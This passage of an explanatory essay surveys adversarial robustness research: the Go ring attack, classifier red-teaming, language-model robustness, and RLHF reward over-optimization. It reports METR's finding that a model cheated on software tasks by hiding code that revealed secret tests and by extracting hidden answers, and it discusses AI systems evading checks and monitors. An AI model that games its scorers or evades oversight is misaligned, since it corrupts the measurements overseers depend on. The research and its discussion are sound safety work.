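The strategy transferred to other programs much better when people played it. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* calls Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, a strong amateur. After studying the adversary's games, he won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest program available on a public Go server. In the one he lost, he still captured the ring. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional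 would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even at 100,000 visits per move, and other players later used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Any Go player can understand this flaw, whereas most of the pixel changes that fool a classifier are invisible to people.

### Three defences and how they fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

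Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a more determined effort to defend Go programs would do better. Several of them had worked on the original attack, and most belonged to FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. They considered Go a favourable case for defenders because it has few legal moves compared with the number of possible pictures, a program can be made robust without weakening its ordinary play, and novices can learn to avoid the ring attack. The researchers wanted a program that would not lose through mistakes a person would avoid, and that nobody could beat with few resources.

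The first defence was KataGo's own adversarial training, which by then had more than doubled. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round the researchers trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. To preserve KataGo's general strength, they had it play only 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

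The third defence changed the type of network. All the programs known to lose to the ring attack probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It beat Go professionals in two of three games, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

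| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
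| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring attack, unchanged | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any person from about 64 visits, so the program in every row was very strong against ordinary opponents. The vision transformer, however, was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search.

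The defences worked against known attacks. After each round, KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. But training the last adversary took only 26% of the computation used to train the program it attacked. The separately trained adversary took less than 5%, and the attack on the December 2023 network that involved no ring took 6%. In the attack without a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then cannot take back the one it needs, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

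The defences did make attacking harder. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly extended its success from low search to high search. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Their nine rounds fell far short of that, and nearly all the reliable attacks they found were variations on the ring, which people easily handle in all its forms.

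Christiano had argued that engineers can train a system on unusual inputs as they appear. In Go, this training stopped each known attack but did not teach the program the general concept. The failure is more informative than the same failure on images, because the program plays Go well and the correct answer is not in dispute.

### Why self-play left the gap

The vision transformer's defeat makes the type of network an unlikely cause and points instead to the way these programs learn. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that fights around ring-shaped groups come in an enormous number of variations, depending on factors such as the size of the ring and whether the group inside it is safe. Self-play explores ordinary fights well enough for the network to learn them, but it rarely produces rings, so the network has too little data about them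 and is left with many flaws. Once an adversary finds one flaw it can exploit, its training does little to push it toward others, which may be why each retrained adversary arrived at a different ring.

He gave a similar explanation for the attack in which KataGo gives away two stones. The rule against repeating positions changes the right move in fewer than one position in a thousand, and the network's predictions in the dangerous positions do not change when the rule does. This blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the network's error about the ring.

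In self-play, KataGo faced a strong opponent that played the way it did, so its training games came from a narrow distribution. A high win rate in such games is average-case evidence, like a test score on photographs. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a related result from the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against a learner trained to beat them. The researchers made only one such training run against each program, so part of that gap could be chance.

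### A filter for injuries in stories

Language models are harder to defend, because their inputs are less limited and the right answer is often a matter of judgement. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a language model as reliable as possible on one narrow task. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) described the project, which Christiano had proposed, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*.

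The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury to any character. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a second, trained as a classifier, estimated the probability that each contained an injury. The system discarded any candidate whose estimate was above a threshold, so it failed only when the classifier missed an injury.

The researchers made the filter very cautious, rejecting any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% probability of describing an injury. This removed roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, yet when people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. This supports Christiano's suggestion that a system can keep a wide margin around what it must never do without becoming much less useful.

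The researchers then put the classifier through three rounds of adversarial training. Contractors searched for injurious passages that it would accept, partly with the help of software, and the researchers retrained it on those passages and measured the effect in two ways.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in a random sample | 2 | 2 |
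| Average time to find a failure, with software help | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without software help | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The random sample contained 100,033 passages, of which people labelled 2.4% injurious. Two misses among those 2,447 injurious passages are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so the sample could not have revealed even a large improvement. Contractors searching for failures did reveal an improvement, because they took about twice as long to find one afterwards, but they could still do so in under an hour.

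The failures that contractors found after training were milder, often implying an injury without describing it. This comparison is based on a small sample of ten examples per classifier, rated by a researcher who did not know which classifier each example had fooled. When the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found worse examples, including direct injuries. They attributed many failures to the limited ability of the model, which had only 304 million parameters, but they expected that larger models would leave them "in qualitatively the same situation".

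### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested that expectation on two families of models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained the models on classification tasks, such as recognising spam, because a changed label is an unambiguous failure. They counted only attacks on inputs that the model had already classified correctly, so that they would not mistake ordinary errors for vulnerability to attack.

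Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On a task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference.

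The pattern recurs in models that score text, including the reward models that developers use in training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three such models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

Adversarial training improved robustness far more reliably than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same level. They also better resisted an attack moderately different from the one used in training, but no model resisted a very different one.

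Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. Let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs for a fixed success rate, which they set at 2%. For a model of a given size the results followed a curve of roughly the form

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, quadrupling the training compute would only double the compute needed for an attack, so the attacker would gain when both sides doubled their compute. But the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. The main evidence for this is one task and one family of models, and Howe and colleagues present the outcome as a possibility. The trend still supports a modest version of the hope that capability helps, in which developers have to train for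 robustness and larger models benefit more from that training.

### Longer reasoning

Some recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI study led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-author of the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning and attacked them in various ways. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased, though the researchers stress that there were important exceptions. They had not trained the models against the attacks, so the gain came from the extra reasoning alone.

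Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. The researchers add that hiding the reasoning does not fully protect a model, for instance when it uses outside tools as it reasons.

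*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the gains are uneven because extra reasoning helps more the closer an attacked input is to the model's training data. Adversarially trained models benefit most because they were trained on such inputs. On this account, reasoning increases the robustness a model already has from training. When the researchers reduced the size of the changes an attacker could make, less robust models began to benefit too, as the explanation predicts.

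These results resemble those for search in Go. KataGo lost less often when it looked further ahead, and the programs with adversarial training benefited more from the same amount of search. Extra computation before a decision lets a system correct a bad first judgement, but it helps less when the system uses the same faulty evaluation to judge the positions it reaches, as KataGo did with the rings.

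### The image field's mistakes, repeated

All these figures depend on the attacks that the researchers tried. In the position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models is repeating the history of image defences, most of which failed once someone designed an adaptive attack. They warn that the field risks "treading water", and point to language-model defences that had already failed after simple modifications to the attack.

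Schwinn and colleagues also explain why the success of an attack is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, but an attack on a language model succeeds if the response is harmful, and people disagree about what is harmful. Researchers often let another language model decide, and Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges did only slightly better than guessing. Some benchmarks also count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never tried to prevent it, so a low score may reflect a design choice.

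Removing the limit on how much an attacker can change the input, a check that exposed faulty attacks on images, also no longer works. Attacks on text have no such limit to begin with, yet automated ones often fail even against models without defences. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so an attacker cannot adjust it by tiny steps along a gradient. In 2025, patient and inventive people still did better than the automated methods, and one team that combined the two approaches succeeded close to 100% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues infer that standard tests overestimate robustness.

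Schwinn and colleagues propose studying narrower questions with clear answers, on open models that others can test again. Howe's classification tasks fit that description, but they are further from how people use chatbots. Schwinn and colleagues argue by analogy, with supporting examples, and do not show that any particular result is wrong. Their argument does give a reason to be cautious about falling attack success rates, including those for longer reasoning, when nobody has adapted the attack to the model.

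Howe and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even the most advanced models remained vulnerable despite concerted efforts to protect them. Better training has made attacks slower and more expensive, and the newest models may be even harder to attack. But none of the studies described here found a model size or an amount of reasoning at which every attack failed.

### Failure without an attacker

Successful attacks on language models show that people can misuse the models, but they are weaker evidence that the models will do harm when nobody is trying to make them. In Ziegler's experiment, contractors using software could find a failure of the original injury filter every 13 minutes, but the same filter missed two injuries in 100,033 passages that nobody had chosen for their difficulty.

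KataGo bears more directly on the alignment argument because it is an optimizer that uses a learned evaluator. On every move it searches thousands of continuations for the one its network rates highest. KataGo plays better the more it searches, whereas it would play worse if the search reliably ended in the evaluator's errors. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before them. Its network learned from positions its own search had reached, and the final score corrected its evaluations. The remaining errors were in positions that an opponent had to lead it into.

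That is evidence against the claim that strong optimization always finds an evaluator's errors. But it comes from a setting where the winner of every game can be determined with certainty and almost no effort. Engineers would have no such check if they asked people to judge an AI system's plans.

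## Training against a learned reward, 2022 to 2026

A chatbot's answer has no final score as a game of Go does. To get helpful answers, developers train a model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on that model. This is the most direct test of the argument that strong selection finds a learned evaluator's errors, because the training itself searches for answers that score highly. Nobody sets out to fool the evaluator, and no perturbation budget keeps the search close to inputs with known labels.

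### From comparisons to a reward

Engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. The engineers then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r$, so that the answers people picked get higher numbers. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

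$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. In the last stage, the chatbot, called the policy in the literature, answers many prompts, and engineers adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model's score can differ from what people want because the model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and because those comparisons record only what labellers picked at the time. Nathan Lambert, in the slides for his course on RLHF, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" and says that over-optimization is common. Over-optimization, a measurable form of Goodhart's law, means pushing the proxy score so high that the true reward starts to fall.

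### A large model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true reward at every stage of training, and paying people for that many judgements was too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

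The engineers optimized against the proxy reward in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the engineers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they update the policy itself to raise its proxy score.

One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten candidates, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Because scores on single prompts vary this much, Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts. The pothole sentence also had a higher gold score than "A sponge", which shows that the gold model's scores do not always match human judgement.

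### Measuring how far training has gone

To compare weak and strong optimization, the researchers needed a measure of how far a policy had moved from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Writing $\pi$ for the optimized policy and $\pi_0$ for the initial one,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

For each answer $y$ that the new policy gives, one asks how many times likelier the answer has become, takes the logarithm, and averages. A KL of 6 means that a typical answer is about 400 times likelier than it was. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, the researchers worked with its square root,

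$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the original policy is exactly $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. With 1,000 candidates it is 5.9, so its square root, $d$, is about 2.4. With 60,000 it is 10.0, and $d$ is about 3.2.

### The two fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues set the average gold score of the initial policy to zero and measured gains in standard deviations. They found that two short formulas fitted the gold score $R$ well:

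$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using data up to 1,000 candidates, before the test with 60,000. It predicted the new results, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gold score is $R=d(1-0.1d)$. It peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=5$, where it is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)=2.5$, and returns to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta=10$. The proxy score kept rising roughly linearly in the experiments, so in the table it gains one point per unit of distance.

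| Distance $d$ | Candidates per prompt needed | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 150 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | $2\times10^{11}$ | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | $7\times10^{43}$ | 10 | 0 |

At a distance of 10, the policy has its highest proxy score so far but is no better than it was before training. Beyond that distance, it is worse. These coefficients are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, and with them no one could sample enough answers to reach the peak. With the real coefficients, the gold scores for some reward models began to fall within the tested range.

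The formula for reinforcement learning bends more slowly. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gold score peaks at about 1.4 when $d=e\approx2.7$ and returns to zero at $d=e^2\approx7.4$. The formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so Gao and colleagues do not trust it very close to the start. Reinforcement learning also moves away from the initial policy much faster, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, whereas best-of-$n$ only chooses among answers that the initial policy would write. Much of that distance is unrelated to reward, so the same $d$ means different amounts of optimization in the two methods. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look alike, except that reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

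These curves settle part of the dispute over whether Goodhart's law needs an adversary. John_Maxwell had objected that no one selects inputs on which an evaluator does badly. No one selected such inputs here, but ordinary training still found the evaluator's errors, though gradually. The gold score rose and then fell along a smooth curve, so a developer who could see it would know when to stop. In practice developers have no gold score and have to pay people to find out where the peak is.

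### Noise, extrapolation and the size of the reward model

If the true reward and the error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, an answer with proxy score $s$ has on average a true reward of

$$s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(e)},$$

where $V$ is the true reward and $e$ the error. Equal variances make half of the score real, as in the earlier example of the winner's curse. Under this formula the true reward grows more slowly than the score but never falls, so noise of this kind cannot explain the downturn.

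Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons the reward model learned from, it may score every longer answer higher, including answers far longer than any it has seen. OpenAI's researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. On this interpretation, $\alpha$ reflects the loss caused by noise and $\beta$ reflects how badly the reward model extrapolates. This is plausible, but the experiments did not separate the effects of noise and extrapolation.

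With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every model size, while $\beta$ fell steadily with parameter count. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

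Larger models are not reliably more robust to attack. Among the text-scoring models compared in 2026, the largest was generally not the most robust.

Two further results weaken the more pessimistic version of the argument. First, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The more capable policy therefore did not exploit the reward model more, although the comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by the standards of 2026. Second, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced the loss. If this is true, an ordinary average-case score helps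 predict how a reward model will behave under optimization, at least when the optimization is as mild as it was here.

The set-up leaves out one large source of error, as its designers acknowledge. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a model trained on their choices learns to prefer such answers too. The experiments cannot show this because the gold model's preferences count as correct by definition. The gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family and may share errors, in which case people would disagree with a proxy more than the gold model did.

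### Penalties and ensembles

Developers commonly keep the policy near its starting point by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two, so that an answer has to score much higher to justify a large change. In Gao's experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting point but did not measurably improve the gold score there. It had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. To the extent that it holds, a penalty can limit the damage from a flawed reward model but does not help developers get more true reward from it.

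Another safeguard is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several reward models separately and combines their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. An answer then has to exploit all the models at once. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) lists several papers showing that such methods reduce over-optimization. In the title of one of them, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble cannot catch an error that all its members share, as Goodfellow's team found in 2014 when they averaged the answers of twelve image classifiers.

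### Whether fragility costs only data

Gao's reward models stayed fixed while the policy trained against them. Developers can instead ask people to compare the policy's latest answers and use the results to update the reward model, which is called online feedback. Researchers debated at length in 2023 how much this helps.

In 2023, FAR.AI published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a post by Adam Gleave, who had also worked on the attacks against KataGo. Gleave rated training on a learned reward among the alignment methods at highest risk of exploitation, because the policy is trained in part to exploit the reward model. He granted that people can correct the reward model during training, but warned that the policy might find new errors faster than people could supply corrections.

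A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* disagreed. If training exploits an error in the reward model, the bad answers appear in the next batch that people judge, and the next reward model learns that they are bad. The people must be hard to fool, but the reward model needs to be right only about the current policy's answers. "We never needed a good robust reward model which works on every input", the commenter wrote. On this view, a fragile reward model only increases the amount of data needed, the KL penalty helps keep each round's search short, and the method degrades gracefully. Christiano had made a similar point in 2018.

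Gao's formula gives this argument a number. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, the total gold score becomes

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single round to $d=7.4$ gains nothing, while four rounds of $d=1.85$ gain about 5.1 in total. This result depends mostly on the assumption that each new reward model is as good around the current policy as the first was around the initial one. Gao and colleagues offered the formula as an estimate to be checked, and expected it to fail for very short rounds. Fresh feedback does not change the loss to noise, which they associate with $\alpha$.

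The post's defender accepted that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, and asked how many it would take. If the reward model generalizes well from each correction, the data needed might grow linearly. If people have to correct most of the exploits one at a time, it might grow exponentially, and then developers "may as well just ditch the reward model" and train on human judgements directly. Explicit adversarial training, with practical amounts of computation, still leaves models open to attack, and the defender saw no reason for the accidental kind in RLHF to do better.

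The critic argued that companies used RLHF widely, that the amount of data it needed did not seem to be a serious problem, that larger models appeared to need less, and that anyone who expected this trend to reverse should explain why. The defender objected that the same reasoning would dismiss every worry about AI safety, because each generation of models had followed instructions better than the last. The critic replied that extrapolating a trend is reasonable until someone gives a specific reason for it to end.

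The defender argued that feedback now mostly steers a model towards something it already knows how to do, but that training a system to outperform people would mean teaching it new abilities. That would take many more training steps, and developers would fall back on the reward model because they could not collect fresh judgements fast enough. The critic doubted that new abilities would have to be taught. A model that predicts human writing very well may already have to be more capable than the writers, so steering could be enough.

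The defender worried mainly that, in the meantime, training might strengthen some part of the system that works against people's interests each time the reward model rewarded bad behaviour. Later corrections might remove that part or only make it harder to detect. The critic expected that exploiting a reward model would produce useless answers, not dangerous ones, and that companies would fix such an obvious commercial defect early.

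One proposal from the defender would help measure the disagreement. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, have people judge the results, and use those judgments to correct the reward model. They would then discard that policy and train the previous version against the corrected reward model, repeating the process until people approved of the results. This is adversarial training for the reward model, with the discarded policies as attackers, and the policy that developers keep is never rewarded for the exploits. It would need more data than ordinary RLHF, and measuring how much more would show what a robust reward model requires.

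### Training without a separate reward model

The critic also argued that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), then a new method, should completely resolve the problem. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The defender suspected that reward hacking would move from an explicit reward model into the policy, and suggested a study similar to Gao's.

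*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports such a study, on DPO and related methods. The paper uses GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality and plots how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but did not cure over-optimization and may have made it worse. The defender's guess was therefore the better one. The explicit reward model was not the source of the problem, since over-optimization also occurs when a policy learns directly from a limited set of comparisons. However, GPT-4 is itself a learned evaluator, so this result has the same weakness as the gold model.

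### How much reward the comparisons can buy

In 2023, neither side had a formula for how the amount of data limits the reward. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data but found no clear pattern. Aouad and colleagues provided a formula in September 2026.

Their theory treats each possible answer's true reward as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers and gives no information about any others. The best anyone can do with the comparisons is therefore to pick the best of those answers, and the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. If $K$ is the KL budget and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

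$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A suitable choice of comparisons provably comes within a constant factor of this limit. The budget and the data have to grow together, because once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimization cannot increase the best achievable reward and may reduce it.

To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and sometimes did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ with noisy labels, so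 the square root is less certain than the logarithm. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ from there would take about $10^{22}$ comparisons. When feedback is collected once and in advance, the number of comparisons needed therefore grows exponentially, as the defender had feared.

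The proof by Aouad and colleagues does not settle the argument in the defender's favour. Part of the logarithm does not come from fragile reward models, because picking the best of $n$ random answers with a perfect judge also yields only $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The proof also assumes that the developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. Online feedback breaks this assumption, since people judge answers that earlier training has already improved. Under Gao's simplified assumptions, the highest gold score that training can reach grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Real online training presumably falls between the two estimates. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive feedback to future work, along with tests on human preferences and on policies that undergo training.

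### A model that games its test

Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture policies that deliberately manipulate their evaluator. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the formulas might fail once models were strong enough.

By June 2026 at least one model was manipulating the programs that scored it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes as its new flagship. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol often succeeded by other means. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the task's secret tests checked. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled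 out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
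| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, while 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

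The scorer here was a set of test programs, so the case gives little evidence about how easily a reward model breaks. The errors were in the code and the task set-up, and METR adds that the wording of its instructions may have affected how often Sol cheated. The case does show that a capable model can search for a scorer's weaknesses during a single task without being asked. Sol found them by reading the code, whereas Gao's policies drifted into their reward models' errors over thousands of training steps. METR caught the cheating because people could look at more than the score.

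The model cheated openly, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.) METR also praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If a developer penalised every plan to cheat that appeared there, the monitor would become another learned reward, and training would favour reasoning that passes inspection, whether or not the cheating had stopped. A future model that misbehaved far less would not reassure METR much either, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that tests before release cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

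## The dispute over who would search for the errors, 2021 to 2026

The argument from adversarial examples to alignment assumes that something will search for a trained system's errors. In the image experiments, researchers searched for them, and in Gao's experiments, ordinary training found a reward model's errors without anyone intending it. From 2021 to 2023, several alignment researchers disagreed about whether an advanced AI system would search for errors in its own values or in the models that supervise it, and whether engineers could build one that would not. They argued mostly in blog posts and their comments, but some later experiments bear on the dispute.

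### Two reasons to expect the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in 2021, just after noticing that he had been mixing up two arguments. One applies when something is optimizing against you. If an AI system has harmful aims and ten clever people check its proposed actions for hidden tricks, the system will probably find a harmful action that they miss. It doesn't help that only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, because the system will choose from that share.

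The other argument applies when nobody is searching but most of the available options happen to be bad. Gradient descent ends up with one of an enormous number of networks that would do well in training, and some of those might have harmful aims and hide them. But gradient descent does not select for the harmful ones. If half the networks it might produce were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be 50%. Shlegeris wrote that for harmful networks that could slip through training, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

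The two arguments imply different measures of progress. If a harmful AI system could get past its checks in 100 ways and engineers block 99 of them, they have gained little, because the system can use the remaining one. If training could produce 100 kinds of harmful network, all equally likely, and engineers rule out 99, they have cut the risk by 99%.

Shlegeris also gives a reason for assuming the worst that doesn't depend on a forecast. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody does, because a method that is secure under this assumption is also secure in easier conditions. This is probably the best defence of the small-perturbation image attacks, which Gilmer's team had criticised for resembling few real ones. But it works only if the assumed attack is at least as hard to resist as the real ones. A later attack on the background pixels of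 Mądry's MNIST network showed that the attack the network was trained to resist did not meet this condition.

### Between a random draw and a full search

Most real processes fall somewhere between these cases, and a short calculation covers the range. Suppose that a share $p$ of the plans a system might produce would do great harm. Suppose also that the system's way of choosing makes no plan more than $k$ times as likely as it would be in a random draw. Then

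$$P(\text{harm})\le k\,p.$$

Choosing the best-scoring of $n$ random plans makes a harmful plan at most $n$ times as likely as choosing one plan at random. Choosing at random from the top-scoring 1% makes it at most 100 times as likely. If one plan in a million is harmful, the best of 1,000 is harmful at most one time in a thousand, even if the evaluator gives every harmful plan a top score. A system that always finds the highest-scoring plan in the whole space has no such limit, so the rarity of harmful plans gives no protection.

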